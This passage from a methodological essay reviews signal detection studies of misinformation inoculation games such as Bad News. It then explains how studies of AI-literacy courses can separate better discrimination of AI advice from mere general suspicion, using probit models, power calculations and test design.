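Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, tested these possibilities with the same headlines and 150 Indian participants. They registered their plan in advance and reversed the order of the two sets for about half of the participants. Average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and response bias did not change significantly either. The sample was large enough to rule out a gain like the one in the original study, but not a gain of about 0.1 standard deviations.

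This makes it unlikely that *Bad News* generally works well for Indian readers, but it doesn't explain the original result. If the second set of headlines had been easier, the 74 people who saw the sets in the original order should have improved too, and they didn't. The headlines were older by then, and the participants came from an online research panel instead of universities, which may have mattered. Each test also contained only two true headlines. Testing more people makes the average for those two headlines more precise, but it doesn't show whether they are typical of true news.

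Seabrooke and colleagues also list the other studies of *Bad News* with separate results for discrimination and bias. In a 2022 experiment with 1,216 players and no comparison group, discrimination rose by 0.02 standard deviations and bias by 0.37. With so many players, any gain in discrimination on those items was probably small.

A study of 516 Swedish school students is more favourable to the game than Seabrooke and colleagues suggest. The students' average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Seabrooke and colleagues call this effect negligible because its reported size is 0.06 standard deviations. But a rise of 0.04 would equal 0.06 standard deviations only if the standard deviation were about 0.67, which is impossible for a score between 0 and 1. With the spread seen in the other studies, the gain would be about 0.2 standard deviations, similar to the gain in the largest study. The Swedish study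 had no comparison group, so it can't show that the game caused the gain.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of inoculation, including van der Linden, who co-wrote the first study of *Bad News*, have since applied signal detection theory to a much larger set of results. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effect in each experiment and the overall effect together. Both games and short videos improved discrimination without making people generally more suspicious or more gullible.

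The two results on discrimination may be compatible, because the later analysis included so many experiments that it could detect a modest gain the earlier one was too small to confirm. The results on response bias are harder to reconcile. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found a clear shift towards calling news false in data from the games' developers, and Graham and colleagues found a similar shift in new data. The analyses used different mixes of experiments and different statistical models, and either difference could explain part of the disagreement.

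In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford, an outside commentator, praises the new analysis for its open data and for registering its plan in advance, and says it moved him back towards thinking inoculation works. But he points out that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake items with unrealistically clear signs of being false, adding more experiments like them won't remove it. He also cites a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, from outside the group, that found more scepticism without better discrimination.

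The choice of items could matter a lot, because researchers wrote many of the fake items themselves to illustrate the techniques that the games teach. People may get better at recognising such items without getting better at judging the news they usually see. In the experiment on practice described earlier, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke tested *Bad News* with a wider range of real headlines, and the game changed neither discrimination nor the general level of belief.

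Conclusions also depend on which studies are pooled. Seabrooke and colleagues discuss a 2023 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, which covered games and many other kinds of inoculation and concluded that inoculation improves people's ability to tell true information from false. But for the studies that both meta-analyses included, Lu and colleagues also found that inoculation mostly lowered belief in real news.

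Another meta-analysis also used signal detection theory, but found no gain in discrimination from prebunking, including inoculation. It pooled individual participants' data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combines 40 studies with 85,373 participants, but it can't help settle whether prebunking improves discrimination. General suspicion would lower both of its outcomes, which are how credible people find misleading content and how likely they say they are to share it.

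There is some evidence that inoculation can have a selective effect. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, researchers checked for general suspicion by separately measuring how people judged true and false statements that supported or opposed climate action. An inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delay, by about 0.11 standard deviations. General suspicion would also have affected their judgement of the other three kinds, including true statements that argued for delay, but the inoculation had no meaningful effect on those.

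Both sides now agree that studies should measure discrimination and response bias separately, which many of the original papers did not do. They still disagree about what the games do. In many experiments, including some by independent researchers, *Bad News* made people more suspicious of news. If it also improves discrimination, the gain is probably small and may depend on the test items. The evidence that inoculation in general improves discrimination is stronger, but it comes mainly from the researchers who developed the approach, and the meta-analysis of 30 experiments found no such gain. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* describes a project to collect the raw data from relevant studies and estimate d′ and c the same way for each, which could show whether the gain appears elsewhere.

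### What carries over to AI education

Studies of AI courses can easily repeat the mistake made in the original papers on the games. Reporting only over-reliance, like reporting only how often people believe fake news, doesn't show whether people's judgement improved or they just became less trusting overall. Puppart and Aru reported both kinds of error for the ChatGPT lesson in Estonia, so d′ and c could be calculated from their results.

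The problem of obvious items also applies here. If some of an AI's correct answers are obviously right, people will accept them even when they distrust the AI. A general warning will then reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than correct ones, and will seem to have taught people to pick out errors. This may have happened in the experiment with tissue samples, where people followed almost all the correct advice with or without a warning.

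Lessons on AI can also teach cues that don't separate good answers from bad ones. A chatbot's wrong answers are often fluent and confident, but so are most of its right ones. People who learn to distrust a confident tone will reject right answers along with wrong ones, just as people who learn to distrust emotional headlines may reject real news.

The size and value of the effects are less likely to carry over, because judging news differs from taking advice. People who rate a headline usually haven't given their own answer first. In the AI studies that count only disagreements, people must give up their own answer to accept advice, and they are already reluctant to do that. The c of +0.63 in the ten datasets measures this reluctance, whereas bias in the news studies measures reluctance to believe a claim. A lesson could make people slower to believe claims in general without making them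 more attached to their own answers.

A first answer also gives people something to judge advice against, which they don't have with most headlines. Someone who knows they guessed has a reason to accept the AI's answer. The closest equivalent for news is a person's existing opinions, which can mislead them. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats the tendency to accept information that fits one's views ("myside bias") as a third factor alongside discrimination and the general threshold for belief.

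People who use the same AI repeatedly can also learn how often it is right and adjust how readily they accept its advice, which can improve their decisions even if d′ stays the same. In the news tests, people judge separate claims, often shown without a source, so they must rely mostly on the claim itself. Extra suspicion is therefore not always a bad result for an AI course, though it usually would be for a game about news. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that most people see far more true news than false, so a general loss of belief would probably do more harm than good. Whether the same is true of AI advice depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree.

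Finally, people who make fake news often use particular techniques to get attention, which a course can teach people to recognise, but an AI's mistakes may have no common style. A false date in a chatbot's answer can look exactly like a correct one, so knowing about manipulation won't help anyone find it.

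## How should a study be designed and analysed to tell the two effects apart?

To separate discrimination from response bias, researchers need a measure of discrimination that stays the same when only people's willingness to accept advice changes. The most common measures change with that willingness.

### Scores that rise with suspicion

Suppose learners at first accept nearly all advice (d′ = 0.59, c = −1.8), and a course then makes them more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

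| c (d′ fixed at 0.59) | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | H − F | Accuracy if half the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−1.8** | 98% | 93% | 0.05 | 52% |
| **−1.0** | 90% | 76% | 0.14 | 57% |
| **0** | 62% | 38% | 0.23 | 62% |

The difference score rises almost fivefold and accuracy rises by 9 points, although discrimination hasn't changed. People who accept nearly everything are also the main target of courses on over-reliance.

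Such learners exist. Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, asked 432 students in computing courses at the University of Florida what 14 short pieces of Python code would output. A chatbot recommended an answer to each, with its reasoning, and six of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. On average, students' answers matched the chatbot's on 98% of the items where it was right and 86% of those where it was wrong. These averages convert to a d′ of about 0.9 and a c of about −1.5.

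Pitts and colleagues scored "appropriate reliance" as the share of the 14 items on which a student accepted a correct recommendation or rejected a wrong one. Students averaged 62%, while a student who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57%. Students who trusted the chatbot more had lower scores (r = −0.42), and the researchers conclude that these students were less likely to distinguish accurate from inaccurate recommendations.

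That may be true, but the score mostly reflects how much of the wrong advice a student accepted. The published standard deviations imply a correlation of about −0.9 between the score and over-reliance. They also imply that students who accepted less of the wrong advice tended to reject slightly more of the correct advice, as we would expect if students differed partly in their general readiness to accept. With a d′ of 0.9, a student whose c is −1 would score 65% and one whose c is −2 would score 59%. If higher trust simply goes with a lower c, trusting students will score lower without judging advice any worse. On a test where the chatbot was right 90% of the time, the same two students would score 86% and 90%, so the more trusting student would look like the better judge.

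Students rated their trust in a questionnaire after the task, when those who had caught the chatbot's errors had good reason to trust it less. Low trust could therefore be a result of good judgement rather than a cause of it.

A trust questionnaire can't replace a count of what people accepted. In this study, trust accounted for about 17% of the variation in the score, and students' ratings of their own AI literacy had a correlation of only 0.03 with it. An evaluator may still want to measure trust, but as a separate outcome.

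### Comparing p-values

Some studies measure both kinds of error but test each one separately. Suppose that over-reliance falls by 12 points after a course (p = 0.016) and under-reliance rises by 7 points (p = 0.16), each with a standard error of 5 points. People then accept 12 points less of the incorrect advice and 7 points less of the correct advice, so the gap between the two grows by only 5 points, with a standard error of about 7 if the two estimates are independent (p = 0.48). Researchers who ran only the separate tests might report that the course reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance, which readers could mistake for evidence of better judgement.

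Treating "not significant" as "no change" is a mistake. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, points out that even very different p-values can come from similar results. A p-value of 0.005 usually counts as strong evidence and one of 0.2 as none, yet they correspond to z-scores of 2.8 and 1.3, only 1.5 standard errors apart. If they came from two identical experiments, the gap would be only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference, because the difference between two results has a larger standard error than either result alone.

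To claim better discrimination, researchers have to test directly whether the course changed acceptance of correct and incorrect advice by different amounts, which statisticians call an interaction. The results for suggested prompts in the French school workshop, described earlier, did not pass this test.

### One model for both effects

A probit regression can estimate the change in d′ and the change in c together:

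P(accept) = Φ(b₀ + b₁Correct + b₂Trained + b₃Correct × Trained)

Each row of data is one person's decision about one piece of advice. "Correct" is +½ if the advice is correct and −½ if it is incorrect. "Trained" is 1 for people who took the course and 0 for the comparison group. Φ turns the sum in brackets into a probability, so the sum itself is a z-score. For the untrained group, this gives:

z(H) = b₀ + ½b₁

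z(F) = b₀ − ½b₁

Subtracting the second line from the first gives b₁, so b₁ is the untrained group's d′. The average of the two lines is b₀, which is −c. For the trained group, b₀ + b₂ replaces b₀, and b₁ + b₃ replaces b₁. So b₃ is the change in d′, and −b₂ is the change in c.

If we treat the imaginary learners before training as the comparison group for courses A and B, the model gives these values:

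| | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Course A** | 0.55 | 0.59 | −0.55 | 0 | 0 | +0.55 |
| **Course B** | 0.55 | 0.59 | −0.55 | 0.46 | +0.46 | +0.55 |

Many programs code "Correct" as 0 and 1 by default, and b₂ then measures only the change in z(F). For course B, b₂ would be −0.78, and reading that as the shift in response bias would overstate the shift by about 40%.

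The basic model treats answers as independent, but answers from the same person are related, and so are answers about the same item. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) handles this by adding random effects, which let the model's values vary from person to person and from item to item. Its example uses artificial data, made to resemble a real lie-detection experiment, in which 106 people watch 40 videos and say whether each speaker is lying. The average d′ is about zero, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.38. Treating the 4,240 answers as independent would narrow the interval to about ±0.08. Much of that apparent precision would be false, because some people are better judges than others and some speakers look dishonest whether or not they are lying.

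Advice from an AI has the same problem, since some correct answers look wrong and some wrong answers look very convincing. In the notation of common packages for the programming language R, a suitable model for a course would be:

`accept ~ correct * trained + (1 + correct | person) + (1 + trained | item)`

The first bracket gives each person their own c and d′. The second lets items differ in how convincing they are and in how much the course affects them. If the model assumed the course affected all items equally, a course that helped with only a few of the test items could seem to help with AI advice in general. The model also needs no correction for people who accept all or none of the advice, because it estimates each person's values partly from everyone else's. Vuorre (2017) explains step by step how to fit models of this kind in *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using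 the brms R package*.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether a course shows an interaction can depend on the units of measurement. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a 100 km car journey. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so equal changes in speed produce unequal changes in travel time.

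Percentages and z-scores can disagree in the same way. Course A has a small interaction in percentages, widening H − F by about 3 points, but none in d′. A course can also change d′ without changing H − F. If another course lowers acceptance of correct advice from 95% to 85% and of incorrect advice from 70% to 60%, H − F stays at 25 points, but d′ falls from 1.12 to 0.78. This is because moving from 95% to 85% takes a larger shift along the bell curve than moving from 70% to 60%.

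Wagenmakers and colleagues build on a 1978 article by Geoff Loftus, who showed that a change of scale can remove an interaction unless the lines on a graph of the results cross. For the lines to cross, people who took a course must accept more correct advice and less incorrect advice than the comparison group. Any sensible scale will then show an improvement. If acceptance of both kinds of advice moves in the same direction, the conclusion depends on the scale, and researchers should justify their choice. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, an article on interactions in psychology, lists yes-or-no outcomes and scales with a floor or ceiling among the situations where the choice of scale matters.

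The Florida results may include an example. Among students with low trust in the chatbot, those with higher self-rated AI literacy had better scores, but this advantage disappeared as trust rose. Pitts and colleagues suggest that even knowledgeable students may stop checking once they trust the system. But anyone who accepts every recommendation scores 57%, however much they know about AI, so the advantage had to shrink as acceptance approached 100%. (The researchers' fitted lines even cross slightly at high trust, but these are straight lines, and the researchers found that the relationship between trust and the score flattens out.)

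Using d′ doesn't remove the problem entirely. Wagenmakers and colleagues include it among the measures that may not have a straight-line relationship to the mental process of interest. The z-score scale is justified only to the extent that signal detection theory describes how people judge advice. A small b₃ is not a secure result if it vanishes under a slightly different model, such as one with unequal spreads.

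### The dispute over difference scores

Misinformation researchers disagree about whether to use difference scores. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue for them. They mainly criticise testing people only on false content, and recommend using the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones as the main outcome. Researchers would use ordinary linear regression to test whether the intervention changes this difference, then look at true and false items separately to see where any change came from.

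Guay and colleagues argue that using a simple difference involves a value judgement, because it assumes that believing one more true item is worth as much as rejecting one more false item. They say that researchers should state this assumption openly or choose different weights, for example giving more weight to true items because people see far more of them. Either way, researchers should fix the weights before the experiment. Guay and colleagues also accept that a study may have another goal, such as reducing belief in false news whatever happens to belief in true news.

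Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, object that the difference in mean ratings also depends on how people use the rating scale. One of their examples is Higham's own marking. The average undergraduate essay got about 70% in Canada, but that is a first-class mark in the UK, so Higham re-marked a batch of essays to bring the average down to about 62%. Higham's opinion of which essays were good and which were poor did not change.

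It might seem that such changes would cancel out when we subtract one average from another. Higham and colleagues show that they don't, using a signal detection model with ratings from 1 to 7 and a d′ fixed at 1:

- If people spread their ratings across the scale, the difference between true and false items is 0.997.
- If people use the scale in the same way but demand more evidence for each rating, it is 1.184.
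- If people mostly answer 1 or 7, it is 2.180.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) varied by only 0.019 across the three cases, so Higham and colleagues recommend it instead. In a real case, the 2022 experiment with 1,216 *Bad News* players, the original researchers concluded from difference scores that discernment had improved, but Higham and colleagues found that the AUC had barely changed.

Higham and colleagues have the better argument on whether a course improved discrimination. But the AUC solves the problem only if people give ratings. Accept-or-reject answers give a single point on the ROC curve, and the usual method of joining the points with straight lines then gives an AUC of exactly ½(1 + H − F). This is the difference score rescaled, so it moves with the cut-off in the same way. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham acknowledge that straight lines underestimate the area under a curved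 ROC. For accept-or-reject answers, d′ from the probit model is the safer choice.

Guay and colleagues' approach is more useful for measuring how much good or harm a course does. People gain from accepting correct advice and lose from accepting incorrect advice, so the overall effect depends on how often they do each, which d′ alone doesn't show. A study should therefore also report acceptance rates and their consequences, weighted by how often the AI is right and how much harm each error does.

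Gawronski, Nahon and Ng (2024), in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, propose a compromise in which researchers first test whether an intervention reduces acceptance of false information, then use d′ and c to find out why. They say an intervention should never lower d′ but need not always raise it, because poor discrimination may not be the problem. They therefore recommend diagnosing the problem before designing the intervention. For an AI course, that means measuring d′ and c in a pilot group before designing the lessons. If learners can already tell good advice from bad but reject too much of it, lessons on spotting errors will probably do little for them.

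### How many people and how many items?

The number of people a study needs depends on how many items each person judges. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.3 in d′, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The approximate number of people in each group is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (s² + v/m) / 0.3²

Here s is the standard deviation of true d′ between people, which we can set at 0.4, and each person judges m correct items and m incorrect ones. The term v/m is the squared standard error of one person's d′, from the earlier formula. If people accept 80% of correct and 60% of incorrect advice, v is about 3.65.

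| Correct and incorrect items per person | People per group | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| **4 and 4** | 190 | 3,000 |
| **10 and 10** | 90 | 3,600 |
| **20 and 20** | 60 | 4,800 |
| **50 and 50** | 40 | 8,000 |

Longer tests need more answers in total but far fewer people, which is usually preferable when each person has to take a course. On the same assumptions, a study as small as the Estonian one on ChatGPT's maths answers would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain in d′ only if the gain was at least about 1.0, more than twice the effect of course B.

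A shift in c is easier to detect, because its standard error from a limited number of answers is half that of d′. If people also vary by 0.4 in c, detecting a change of 0.3 takes about 70 people per group with four items of each kind, instead of the 190 needed for d′. This may partly explain why the lessons and warnings described earlier affected caution more consistently than they affected discrimination.

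A study needs more participants if the test has a realistic error rate. With 36 correct and four incorrect items, it needs about 110 people per group, compared with 60 if the 40 items are split evenly between correct and incorrect.

These figures are too optimistic if the course helps more with some items than with others. Suppose its effect varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the z-score scale, and everyone judges the same four correct and four incorrect items. The chance of detecting a gain of 0.3 then never exceeds about 56%, however many people take part, because the result depends too much on which eight items the researchers picked. Researchers can fix this by writing many more items and giving each person a random selection. The formula is also rough when each person judges only a few items, so researchers should simulate data from the model they plan to use and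 check how often it detects the effect.

### Building the test

If the AI's wrong answers are all on hard questions, people can seem to detect errors by rejecting advice whenever a question looks hard. To prevent this, researchers can prepare a correct and an incorrect AI answer to each question and randomly choose which one each person sees. They can get both by asking the AI the same question many times, so that the errors are ones the AI actually made. A pilot test can identify answers that are so obviously right or wrong that nearly everyone judges them correctly. Such answers can make a general rise in suspicion look selective. This design also stops people from using question difficulty to spot errors, which may be useful in real life. A course that teaches people to be careful with hard questions therefore needs a second test in which the errors fall where they usually do.

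An even split of correct and incorrect advice is efficient, but it can mislead people about how often the AI is right and reward the wrong cut-off for accepting its advice. One solution is to randomly assign people within each group to a test where either half or, say, 10% of the advice is wrong. If the course raises d′ by a similar amount on both tests, the gain probably doesn't depend on the error rate. Researchers can also compare c on each test with the best cut-off for that test. They should give trained and untrained people the same information about the AI's accuracy, or give neither group any.

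Some trained and untrained people should also answer the questions without AI. In the Florida study, a student who worked out the right answer alone counted as having accepted the chatbot's recommendation, so we can't tell how much of the 98% was acceptance. A group without AI would show that, and also whether a course had improved people's knowledge of the subject, which would raise d′ even if they learned nothing about AI. Collecting first answers before the course, as discussed earlier, keeps the course from changing which disagreements count.

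The comparison group should also get a lesson, equally long but on another topic, such as the history of AI, because people may try harder after any lesson. Zloteanu and Vuorre's example, which uses artificial data, shows the risk of comparing a course with no lesson at all. One group was trained to read emotions and another was taught a bogus method. Compared with no training, both kinds of training seemed to improve discrimination, with about a 99% probability that each effect was above zero.

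People should accept or reject each piece of advice and also rate how likely it is to be correct, for example from 1 to 6. The ratings let researchers check whether the two bell curves have equal spreads, but they can't replace the decision. Gawronski and colleagues describe a study in which American partisans were good at telling true political information from false when asked whether it was true, but were no more likely to say they would share true information than false. They were also much more reluctant to share information than to call it true, and this extra caution did not make their choices more accurate.

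The main test should use new questions, and a further test with a different AI or subject can show how far the learning extends. Researchers should repeat the test with another set of new questions some weeks later, because a single test straight after the course can't show what lasts. Suspicion might fade while knowledge of the AI's errors remains, or people might remember only that they should be wary.

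### Showing that something did not change

To claim that a course improved discrimination without making people more suspicious, researchers must show that the change in d′ is clearly above zero and that the change in c is too small to matter. A non-significant change in c doesn't establish the second point, so they need to choose equivalence bounds in advance, meaning the largest change they would consider negligible, and then show that all plausible values of the change in c lie inside them.

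Zloteanu and Vuorre use bounds of ±0.1 for d′ in their example, but they call the choice arbitrary and say researchers should base theirs on theory or practical needs. One way to choose bounds is to convert a change in d′ into a number of correct decisions. For someone with a d′ of 0.59 and a neutral cut-off, a gain of 0.1 means handling about two more of every 100 pieces of advice correctly, and a gain of 0.2 means about four more. A school might reasonably decide that only the larger gain matters.

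Narrow bounds require large studies. With 20 correct and 20 incorrect items per person and the same assumptions as before, a study needs about 590 people per group to have an 80% chance of confirming that d′ changed by less than 0.1 when the true change is zero. Bounds of ±0.2 require about 150 per group. Most studies of AI education are much smaller than that, so a finding of no significant change in discrimination is usually inconclusive.

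### A reporting template

The example below fills in the template for an imaginary trial of course B, with 60 people per group.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| **Signal and response** | The signal is correct AI advice, and the response is accepting it |
| **Comparison group** | A lesson of equal length on the history of AI |
| **Test** | 20 correct and 20 incorrect items per person, drawn at random from 200 new questions |
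| **Correct advice accepted** | 80% in the comparison group, 70% after the course |
| **Incorrect advice accepted** | 60% in the comparison group, 30% after the course |
| **Change in d′ (b₃)** | +0.46 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.67) |
| **Change in c (−b₂)** | +0.55 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.71) |
| **Bounds for "no change"** | ±0.2 for both measures, set before the trial |
| **Accuracy without AI** | 51% in the comparison group, 52% after the course |
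| **Advice handled correctly if the AI is right 90% of the time** | 76% in the comparison group, 70% after the course, if acceptance rates stay the same |
| **Delayed test** | The same measures after six weeks, with new items |

If there is room for only one line of results, the most useful line gives each group's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice, along with the numbers of people and items. Readers can use these to calculate approximate d′ and c.
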